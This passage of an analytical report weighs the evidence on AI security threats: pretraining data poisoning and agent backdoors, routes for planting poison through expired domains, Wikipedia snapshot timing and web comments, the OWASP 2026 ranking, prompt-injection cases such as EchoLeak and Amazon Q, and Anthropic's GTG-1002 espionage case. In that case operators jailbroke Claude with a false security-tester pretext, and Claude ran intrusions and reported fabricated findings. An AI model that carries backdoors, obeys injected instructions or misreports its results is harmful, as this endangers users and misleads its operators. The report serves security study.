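The rule does not extend to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted text harms a model's general quality, with no trigger involved. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, approximately followed

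Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. So here the share does matter. The two results are compatible, probably because a rare trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts what the poison teaches about it. General quality depends on everything the model reads, and an attacker who wants to ruin it has to outweigh a great deal of good text.

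### A harmful action took far more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to produce an agent that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing, which is a more serious harm than a model that produces gibberish. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types computer commands. The most effective poison didn't look like an attack because it stated in ordinary prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine fix, that a certain situation calls for the malicious command.

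The researchers tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 tries produced the malicious command, measured after all the clean training.

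| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works favours the attacker. A backdoor that works in 8 percent of independent tries would score about 93 percent on this measure. Hu and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times.

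The amount of poison is the bigger difference from the 2025 experiment. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005 percent of their data, so 0.1 percent corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare characters worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20.0 percent for the full dose in a matching run. A dose twenty times larger than the smallest did slightly worse, at 0.8 percent, which they attribute to noise because they trained only one model at each lower dose. The backdoor didn't disappear at the lower doses, but citing "250 documents" as the number needed to hijack an agent combines two different experiments.

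These results also can't show whether such a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, as in the older work.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues imitated this stage by training their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 percent, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. This is like safety training against misbehaviour that the developer expects, but a developer has no such examples for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

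The team says it did not demonstrate a complete attack, because it had not shown that its backdoors survive realistic later training. Hu and colleagues contradict this by citing the experiment as evidence that the backdoors do survive such training.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied a subtler attack, meant to make a model prefer one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 percent poisoned data, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction training on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it fell less, from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

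So larger models lost more of the poison's effect in this study but kept more of it in Hu and colleagues' study. The type of poison may explain the difference. Later training can shift a general leaning towards Boeing because it affects many ordinary answers, but a rule about one unusual situation may never come up in that training. Neither study tested models above 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to commercial models would be risky.

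### Getting the documents into the training set

In all these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker has to get it there from outside. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

The first attack works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Whoever uses the dataset downloads the images later, and by then some of the domains have expired and are for sale. A buyer can put any image at the listed address. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 percent of each of the ten datasets the team examined, and at least 0.79 percent of the most vulnerable one.

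The second uses Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can change a page just before its turn. The vandalism then stays in the copy even after editors correct the live page.

Carlini and colleagues reported the problems to the datasets' maintainers. Six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits. Maintainers have since partly repaired the weakness behind the 2023 prices, but integrity checks can't detect a page that was already malicious when the dataset's makers first collected it.

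Graf and colleagues looked at that case, in which an attacker posts comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data as the product of three steps:

- 3.4 percent of 181,857 sampled web pages had comments;
- 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text;
- 5.5 percent of the resulting pages passed the filters for form, language and quality.

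0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skips them would need to post only about 6,300 times if every site accepted the comment, but many would block it as spam. The team posted nothing on real websites, and its filters came from one open project, Dolma 3, so a commercial developer's filters could let through more or less poisoned text.

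This estimate and the 250-document result concern different kinds of poison, so combining them doesn't show that the attack is practical. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web text before another model trains on it. This removed the gibberish type of poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. The 250-document result used the gibberish type, which is among the least likely to get through where developers rewrite their data.

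In its account of the 2025 experiment, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the dataset, not the number of documents required. It reasons that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This is right for an attacker with a guaranteed page, but one who posts comments that may not be included must write as many posts as the number of documents required divided by the chance of inclusion. A lower requirement therefore does make that attack easier.

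Developers can't count on filters to find well-disguised poison either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that three programs that look for unusual text in fine-tuning data found none of the poisoned examples in most configurations. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences that act on the data, and its tests included a defender who knew the exact method and target. Both papers concern fine-tuning data, where poisoned examples can pass for ordinary ones, but random gibberish should be much easier to spot.

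### Evidence from deployed models

The steps an attacker has to complete rest on different grades of evidence:

| Step | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Place material where dataset builders will collect it | Expired domains for sale in ten real datasets; comments posted on test websites | Shown in a laboratory, with measurements of real datasets |
| Get it past curation | Simulated comments and one open set of filters | Shown in a laboratory |
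| Create a simple backdoor with a fixed number of documents | Models of up to 13 billion parameters | Shown in a laboratory |
| Make a harmful backdoor survive later training | Models of up to 4 billion parameters, with a weak effect at 2,500 documents | Shown in a laboratory |
| Do the same to the largest commercial models | Extrapolation from small models | Argued in principle |

None of these experiments carried the same poisoned data all the way from a public website to a finished model. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and the 2026 studies add only experiments. For large general-purpose language models, this evidence therefore doesn't reach the fourth grade of evidence, real attacks, and it doesn't show how often such attacks occur or what losses they cause.

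As with EchoLeak, the lack of known victims is only weak reassurance. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 percent on general tests and the clean one scored 58.3, so such tests would not reveal the backdoor. But an attacker who plants text today may wait months for a model trained on it, and won't know which developers collected it or whether they kept it. A criminal who sends an injected email can try again the same afternoon, which may be a reason to expect fewer attempts at poisoning.

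The controls outside the model that limit prompt injection also apply to backdoors. Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before the agent carries it out, because even a well-hidden backdoor must eventually produce its command.

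## Prompt injection in the incident record: the OWASP ranking of 2026

A criminal can repeat a failed prompt injection within hours, so if the attack is popular, it should have left many traces by now. OWASP, the non-profit whose Risk Rating Moia and colleagues used, looked for such traces when it ranked the main risks to language-model applications in 2026. In addition to its usual vote among practitioners, it used an incident record of reported failures, vulnerabilities and attacks. The voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident record alone.

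### How OWASP made the list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes Top 10 lists that developers use to decide which weaknesses to deal with first. Its list for language models came out in 2023 and was updated in 2025, according to the OECD's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*. Both editions relied on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out.

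While preparing the second major version, Wilson's team surveyed specialists about "emerging risks that they're seeing that may not be showing up in our data", as Malware News quotes him, so some disagreement between the experts and the data is no surprise. People who work on prompt injection every day may know about attacks that never reach a database, but they may also overestimate the problem. Many of them also have a commercial interest. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and OWASP (2026) names several security firms among the project's sponsors.

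For the 2026 edition, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and they found enough detail to categorize 6,639 of the records. The vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and the records counted for the rest. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leaders as explaining that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners.

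| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text that the model reads makes it act against its instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The system reveals confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Models, data or software from suppliers are unsafe |
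| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone tampers with training data or with the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or exhausts capacity |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or programs rely on false or misleading output |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Developer instructions and other hidden input leak |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The index used to look up documents has flaws |
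| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

These ranks come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor blog post that quotes the OWASP document at length. A high rank doesn't imply a high grade of evidence. For example, data and model poisoning ranks fifth, although the evidence on poisoned pretraining comes from experiments.

The vote and the incident records differed most visibly on two entries. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that, according to OWASP, it would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records. The two sources agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, and both supported the rise of excessive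 agency.

### What a quarter of the weight can do

Suppose that each risk gets one score from 0 to 100 from the voters and another from the records. OWASP's weights would then give

combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × record

All the scores in this table are invented:

| Risk | Vote | Record | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 |
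| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 |

Misinformation comes last in this vote but overtakes vector weaknesses once the records are included. Prompt injection stays first although it has the lowest score in the records. It would lose first place to disclosure if the records had more than about 29 percent of the weight, and it would come third at 50 percent. Different scores would change these thresholds, but the rank of a risk that scores well in only one source will always depend on the weights. It would therefore help to know whether the project leaders fixed the weights before they saw the results. ReversingLabs's account of their reasoning doesn't include this.

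The formula itself also matters. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

because it was first in the vote and no better than eleventh in the records. A risk that came second in both would have scored 2.0, and a lower average rank is better. Invicti says that vote and records "fully agree" on sensitive information disclosure. If that means second place in both, averaging the ranks would have put disclosure first.

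OWASP probably combined scores of some kind, and prompt injection won the vote by a large margin. The leaders may instead have allowed for their own explanation of the low count. Invicti calls that explanation the main reason prompt injection holds the top spot, which is hard to reconcile with ReversingLabs' account that the balance of vote and data determines every final rank. Anyone with the vote totals and the number of records in each category could check the result.

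### What a record stands for

OWASP (2026) describes the new edition as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents". An entry in a vulnerability database records a weakness that someone found in a product and reported, not necessarily an attack or accident, which is what most readers would understand by "incident". EchoLeak, for example, has an entry but no known victims.

A vulnerability database lists each vulnerability once, however often criminals have used it, if at all. A database of harms records events, so one unreliable product can generate dozens of entries. When OWASP pools the two, its entries don't all count the same thing, and a category's rank depends partly on which kind of database collects that sort of problem.

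This probably raises misinformation's rank in the records. OWASP defines misinformation as any incorrect or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision, whether or not an attacker caused it. A chatbot that invents a refund policy may well make the news and enter a database of harms. Misinformation's high rank is good evidence that wrong answers cause trouble, which voters seem to have underrated. But a security team can't use that rank to judge which methods attackers are more likely to try.

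Vulnerability databases also have gaps. The best-known catalogue, CVE, assigns numbers to publicly reported software flaws, and the National Vulnerability Database builds on it. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (Jericho, 2015) criticised a news report that SQL injection flaws had surged to a three-year high. The research behind the report had counted entries in the National Vulnerability Database, but CVE isn't guaranteed to include all public disclosures, so a change in the count may reflect a change in coverage. These databases may cover prompt injection less well than SQL injection, because a CVE entry normally describes a flaw in a particular product, and a weakness that all language models share doesn't fit that format easily.

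The developer emmanuelgjr uses "incident" broadly in the public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which includes actual attacks, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and security testers' findings. Each kind of test in NVIDIA's garak, a program that tests models for weaknesses, has its own entry. In an announcement of the dataset, emmanuelgjr gives a total of 7,725 "real-world and research incidents" and grades entries as curated, reviewed or automatic. The total is close to OWASP's 7,714, but that doesn't establish that OWASP used this dataset.

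The security company PointGuard AI, which applies a stricter rule, had documented nearly 80 significant incidents across 2025 and early 2026, more than half of them in the first 90 days of 2026. Its list includes demonstrated vulnerabilities as well as attacks, so not all of these incidents had victims. OWASP's collection is nearly a hundred times larger. The two cover different periods and subjects, but much of the gap must come from what each project counts.

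To turn a count like this into a rate, OWASP would also need the number of systems at risk, which has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, in which 82 percent said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. If the number of injections had stayed level over that year, the rate per organisation using the technology would have fallen by about a third. OWASP's count also includes no estimate of losses, so it doesn't reach the fifth grade of evidence (frequency and loss).

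### How accurate the sorting was

OWASP's classifiers set aside 1,075 records, about 14 percent of the total, for lack of detail. If the other 6,639 were spread evenly over ten categories, each would have about 664, fewer than the number set aside. Including the discarded records would change the ranking only if their mix of categories differed from the rest. It is quite possible that their share of prompt injection cases differs, because a brief report may include the fact that data leaked but not how the attacker got it.

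The classifiers may also have sorted some records wrongly. The descriptions of the method by ReversingLabs and Invicti don't give an error rate, which matters most for a category with few records. Let N be the true number of injection records among a total of T. If the classifier recognises a share s of them and wrongly adds a share f of all other records, it will report

reported number = s × N + f × (T − N)

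Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of the 6,639 records involve an injection, and that the classifier recognises 60 percent of those and mislabels 1 percent of the others. It would label 240 + 62 = 302 records as injections, about a quarter fewer than the true number. If it mislabelled a larger share of the others, the total could be too high instead.

OWASP could correct for this by having people label a random sample of the records, estimating s and f from that sample, and solving the equation for N. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check of this kind on a similar project, which uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Two experts read reports independently, and the team compared eight models with them to find out whether models could classify incidents as consistently as people do.

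### OWASP's explanation for the low count

The project leaders call the low count of prompt injections a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes them as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates the risk, and prompt injections would increase sharply if companies stopped spending money on defenses.

The idea that prompt injection is rare in the incident record because defences are working is a hypothesis, but several summaries of the ranking present it as a finding. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) says that prompt injection almost disappears from the public databases because companies have deployed filters on a massive scale. Invicti says that low incident counts mean the defences are working. Neither reports how many attacks those defences stopped.

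The retest by Nasr and colleagues gives the hypothesis some support. The fixed list of attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so criminals who copy known injections from the internet would often fail against a recent model. If most would-be attackers work this way, defences could keep the count low.

But the same retest showed that attackers who adapt can defeat most defences, and OWASP's leaders seem to agree. Their central advice is to limit what a fooled model can do rather than keep trying to build one that can't be fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers improve their injections faster than models learn to detect them. If he is right, any defences keeping the count low must be mainly limits on what the model can do, and OWASP would need evidence that most companies have such limits. The rise of excessive agency to third place suggests that many do not.

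Sensitive information disclosure also counts against the hypothesis. Voters ranked it second, and companies work hard to prevent leaks too, for both legal and commercial reasons, yet the records contain many leaks. Effort could explain the difference only if defences worked much better against injection than against leaks in general, and the research on defences does not suggest that they do.

More security work can even raise the number of entries in a vulnerability database. Entries exist because someone looked for flaws and reported them, so a company that pays researchers to attack its assistant will probably produce more entries than one that doesn't. Security work can also lower the count when engineers fix a flaw before release and never publish it. It is therefore uncertain whether more work raises or lowers the count in this part of OWASP's collection.

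The explanation also makes the ranking hard to refute, a problem Herley describes in security claims generally. A high count of injections would have confirmed injection's first place, and the defence effect lets injection keep that place despite a low count. To avoid this, OWASP would have to name in advance a result that would lower the rank.

### Three rival explanations

Attackers may have easier methods than prompt injection. To steal files through an email assistant, a criminal has to learn which product the company uses and write an injection that gets past its filters. A fake login page that collects an employee's password may take less work and give access to the same files. If so, there would be few injections to record even if defences were weak. Attackers could quickly turn to injection, though, if someone sold ready-made injections or if agents gained access to more valuable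 accounts.

Victims may not notice a prompt injection, since it can include an instruction to conceal it, as EchoLeak's did. A company that later finds its data for sale might blame a stolen password. A company that does identify the injection may have no duty to report it. Constantin (2026) noted in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* in September 2026 that a European reporting duty had begun five days earlier but was "aimed elsewhere".

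The databases may also file injections under other headings. DCOD describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains the ways in, which are injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that pass the attack on or make it worse, such as excessive agency and improper output handling. The centre contains the results, which are leaked data, runaway consumption and misinformation. A single attack can pass through all three rings, as EchoLeak did. It began with an injected email, got data out through an image that the client loaded automatically, and ended in disclosure. A classifier that must choose one heading for such an attack could reasonably take it from any of the three rings.

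The published results partly fit this explanation. Disclosure and misinformation, two of the three outcomes at the centre of the diagram, ranked high in the incident records, while prompt injection, an entry point, ranked low. Runaway consumption is less clear, because Help Net Security attributes its rise to the voters. OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for agents, and the leaders say that a risk moves to that list once the model can act using tools and memory. It is unclear how the classifiers treated injections against agents, where injection can do the most damage.

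### What would separate the explanations

For actual attacks, as opposed to vulnerabilities, the number of injection records is roughly

records = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed and reported × share filed as injection

Each explanation lowers a different factor, and readers can't tell which one from the total. The database contains 20 records in each of the four invented cases below.

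| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed and reported | Filed as injection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 40% | 50% | 100 |
| Cheaper methods | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 100 |
| Victims don't notice | 100,000 | 10% | 0.4% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Other headings | 100,000 | 10% | 40% | 0.5% | 10,000 |

The number of successful attacks differs by a factor of 100, and the reason for spending money on defences differs too. Companies should keep paying for defences if they are strong, but some of that money would do more good elsewhere if attackers prefer other methods.

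Misfiling is the easiest explanation to test, since OWASP already has the records. Reviewers could draw 300 at random from those filed under disclosure and look for an injected instruction at the start of each attack. If they found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of misfiled injections in that category. Finding 60 would mean that roughly a fifth of the recorded leaks began with an injection. Reviewers would need to count separately any reports with too little detail to show how the attack began.

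Security teams could look for unnoticed attacks by leaving a fake password in the files an assistant can read. If someone tries to use the password, the file has leaked, and the assistant's logs may show an injected instruction that caused the leak. They could also search old logs for instructions hidden in incoming mail, followed by unusual requests to outside addresses.

Decoy assistants would help show whether the low count of recorded incidents reflects strong defences or a lack of interest among attackers. Researchers could set up assistants with ordinary email addresses, realistic but worthless files and no filters. If many injected messages arrive and succeed, attackers are trying, and defences may explain the low count elsewhere. If almost none arrive, attackers are probably using other methods. Some attackers might recognise the decoys, so researchers would also want counts of blocked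 attempts from real companies. Vendors of filters have such counts, but they have a reason to overcount attacks.

On present evidence, misfiling deserves the most attention, because it is to be expected from OWASP's own diagram and can be tested with existing records alone. The defence effect may contribute, especially against copied attacks, but no published measurement shows that it is the main cause.

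### Documented cases

The individual cases below show which grade of evidence prompt injection has reached. All except EchoLeak come from a report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. Help Net Security summarises that report in its article on government use.

| Case | What the injected text did | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Morris II | An email made an assistant write further emails with the same instructions and sensitive data | Researchers' demonstration in a laboratory |
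| EchoLeak | An email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an outsider | Researchers' demonstration on a deployed product |
| GeminiJack | A shared document or calendar entry made Google's enterprise search send data outside | Researchers' demonstration on a deployed product |
| Antigravity | A documentation page made a coding assistant send out code and a cloud access key | Researchers' demonstration on a deployed product |
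| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An update told a coding agent to delete files and cloud resources | Real attack, with no reported loss |

Morris II is a worm, a program or message that copies itself and spreads. In the demonstration, a malicious email entered the collection of documents that an assistant searched when it wrote replies. Each time the assistant retrieved that email, its reply could repeat the email's instructions and infect the next recipient's assistant. The demonstration does not show that such a worm has spread among real users.

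GeminiJack needed only a document or calendar entry that the company's search tool would later retrieve. Google responded by separating Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise. Like EchoLeak, the Antigravity demonstration got data out through a service that the default settings already allowed. A designer can close this kind of gap without making the model more resistant to prompt injection.

The Amazon Q case is different because the malicious text reached a product that people were using. Amazon Q is a coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. In July 2025 an update to the extension included a prompt instructing the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove data stored in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, issued a patch two days later and published a security bulletin. The case belongs in the fourth grade of evidence, real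 attacks, because the prompt went out in a genuine release, although Help Net Security's article groups it with proof-of-concept scenarios. The article doesn't mention any customer who lost data.

Even this case offers limited support for the threat that worries most companies, because the text arrived in the product's own update rather than in an email or web page that the agent read. The attacker needed a way to change the software, which the outsider in the email assistant example doesn't have. OWASP could classify the event as prompt injection, as a supply-chain failure, or, because the agent could destroy cloud data, as excessive agency. A database that accepts demonstrations would count all five cases in the table, while one restricted to actual attacks would count only Amazon Q and might not classify it as an injection.

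### Counting instructions on the open web

Researchers could also measure attempts on public websites, because an injection aimed at browsing agents has to be where those agents can read it. They could scan a large sample of pages for text that addresses a language model and is hidden from human visitors. Not every page with such text would be an attack, since some of the text would come from security researchers, pranksters, or site owners who want a flattering summary.

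Even a low rate could matter to an agent that reads many pages. Suppose that one page in 10,000 contained a harmful instruction and an agent opened 50 pages per task. Its chance of meeting at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.005

or about one task in 200. The calculation assumes that agents pick pages at random. An attacker would try to do better than that by placing the text on pages that agents often visit, such as reviews of popular products or answers to common programming questions, so a scan should sample those separately.

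Such a scan would miss injections in emails, private documents and calendar entries. Researchers would also have to repeat it, since one scan cannot show a trend and attackers can remove a page after a few hours. To estimate harm, they would need to test how often current agents follow the injected instructions it finds, and whether those agents have access to anything worth stealing.

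## Reports of attackers using language models

OWASP's records concern attacks on AI applications. Attackers can also use a language model as a tool against ordinary computer systems, and two prominent claims about this date from 2025. Anthropic reported that a spy group had used its model Claude for most of the work in a hacking campaign. A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management attributed about 80 percent of ransomware attacks to AI. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

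### What Anthropic observed

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes an operation that it detected in mid-September 2025 and investigated over the next ten days. The company calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsors the group. GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

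If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into 10 to 20 percent of its targets. This isn't a success rate for AI attacks in general, because people chose the targets and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them.

The operators built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of the model. They first jailbroke the model by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Claude then surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy agency. People approved the riskier steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it, and decided which data to take. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers commonly use.

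This is evidence of the fourth grade, a real attack. A model's developer is well placed to provide it because the developer can have the requests sent to the model, as Anthropic did here. A victim may be able to reconstruct what an intruder did but can rarely tell whether a person or a program decided on each step.

But Anthropic could observe only how attackers used Claude. It says the case "likely" reflects how they use other leading models, which commits the surrogate fallacy from the audit of research papers because it draws a conclusion about models that nobody examined. Anthropic also doesn't say which version of Claude the attackers used, so readers can't tell how far the weaknesses the model showed in the campaign apply to its successors.

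### What "80 to 90 percent" refers to

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it did not publish the calculation or the unit of work it used. It also applies the same split to two other quantities, which are not equivalent to tactical work or to each other. The full report attributes 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" to people, while the shorter web summary attributes 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign" to the AI.

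Two worked examples in the full report allow a rough check. Each lists the steps Claude and the operator took, with a range of times for both.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Claude's share of the time | Claude's share of the listed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% | 9 of 11 (82%) |

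The estimate is therefore plausible for these stages, although the figure depends on whether one counts time or steps. But the examples leave out the time people spent choosing targets, building the software and checking Claude's results. Anthropic would have seen little of that work unless the operators used Claude for it.

The operators may have spent a good deal of time checking Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic says the operators had to validate every claimed result carefully, and it regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An estimate of total human effort would have to include the time spent checking, which Anthropic had no way to measure.

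Even a small human share of the work can be indispensable. According to the web summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, and the intrusions would not have gone beyond the survey stage without their approval.

Anthropic's web summary originally said the attack made "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody could type instructions that fast, so the corrected figure still supports the claim that software was running the model automatically. It is not evidence that the model made good decisions, since a program can send useless requests just as fast.

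### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, which would have let other companies search their own logs for the same intruder. It also named no victims, and neither publication cites an agency or security firm that confirmed the findings.

Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding details, since victims often want confidentiality and publishing indicators can disrupt an investigation. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account. The public can't do so because all of its information comes from Anthropic.

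Some of Anthropic's claims need outside confirmation more than others. Its own records can show that certain accounts sent Claude requests typical of an intrusion. They are weaker evidence that an intrusion succeeded, because Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how. It also gives no evidence for attributing the attacks to China.

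Anthropic has commercial reasons both to play down the case and to publicize it. The case is embarrassing for a company that promotes its safeguards, but it also advertises what Claude can do, and Anthropic uses it to recommend that security teams adopt AI. Confirmation from a victim or a national agency would be stronger evidence than technical indicators, because the group relied on common tools and many legitimate testers would leave similar traces.

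### How the ransomware paper counted

The working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) linked 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware incidents it reported, or 80.83 percent, to "AI-enabled" groups. Readers can find the paper's main errors in its own tables. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells an AI-based product for managing cyber risk.

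They counted incidents by group. If they considered a group a user of AI, all its attacks went into the AI total, and they describe no check of whether AI had played a part in any particular attack. The true share would be

share = (a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

where n is the number of attacks by each group and a is the fraction of them that involved AI. The paper's method sets a to 1 for every group labelled as a user of AI. If those groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, the share would have been about 8 percent.

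The total of 2,811 is not a count of all ransomware either. It is the sum of the 2024 figures for the ten groups in one of the paper's tables:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | In the AI total? | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page headed "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" |
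| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security firm's post on detecting Cactus |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security firm's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security firm's report on the group's alleged use of AI |

So 80.83 percent is eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups that the researchers selected. Elsewhere they say that the ten account for almost 80 percent of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight would account for about 65 percent of all attacks, and AI may not have played a part in every one of those. In the table's heading, the researchers also describe all ten groups as "AI associated", including the two that are missing from the AI total.

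The same method applied to the paper's 2023 figures gives 2,262 attacks out of 2,751, or 82.2 percent, which would mean that AI's share of ransomware fell slightly in 2024. The result is meaningless because each group keeps the same label from year to year. The share therefore changes with how active each group is, not with whether it has started to use AI.

### What the critics showed

*Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, Gooding's October 2025 article for the security company Socket, reports that the paper offered no dataset and no definition of "AI-enabled". Gooding also found that none of the US government advisories the paper cited mention AI. The four groups for which the paper cited such an advisory account for 1,707 attacks, three-quarters of those it counted as AI-enabled.

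The page cited for Akira is a forecast of attacks in 2025, so it can't show what the group did in 2024. Of the eight groups, only FunkSec has a source whose title describes present use of AI, and FunkSec accounts for 2.6 percent of the 2,811 attacks. Siegel and colleagues also cite a Microsoft post and a public list on GitHub for a wider table of 29 threat actors said to use AI.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and pointed to historical errors. Siegel and colleagues described the group REvil as using AI to set its ransom demands, although REvil was active before the generative AI boom and the claim appears in none of the cited sources. Their examples of AI-powered attacks also include Emotet, malware that had disappeared years earlier, and WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017.

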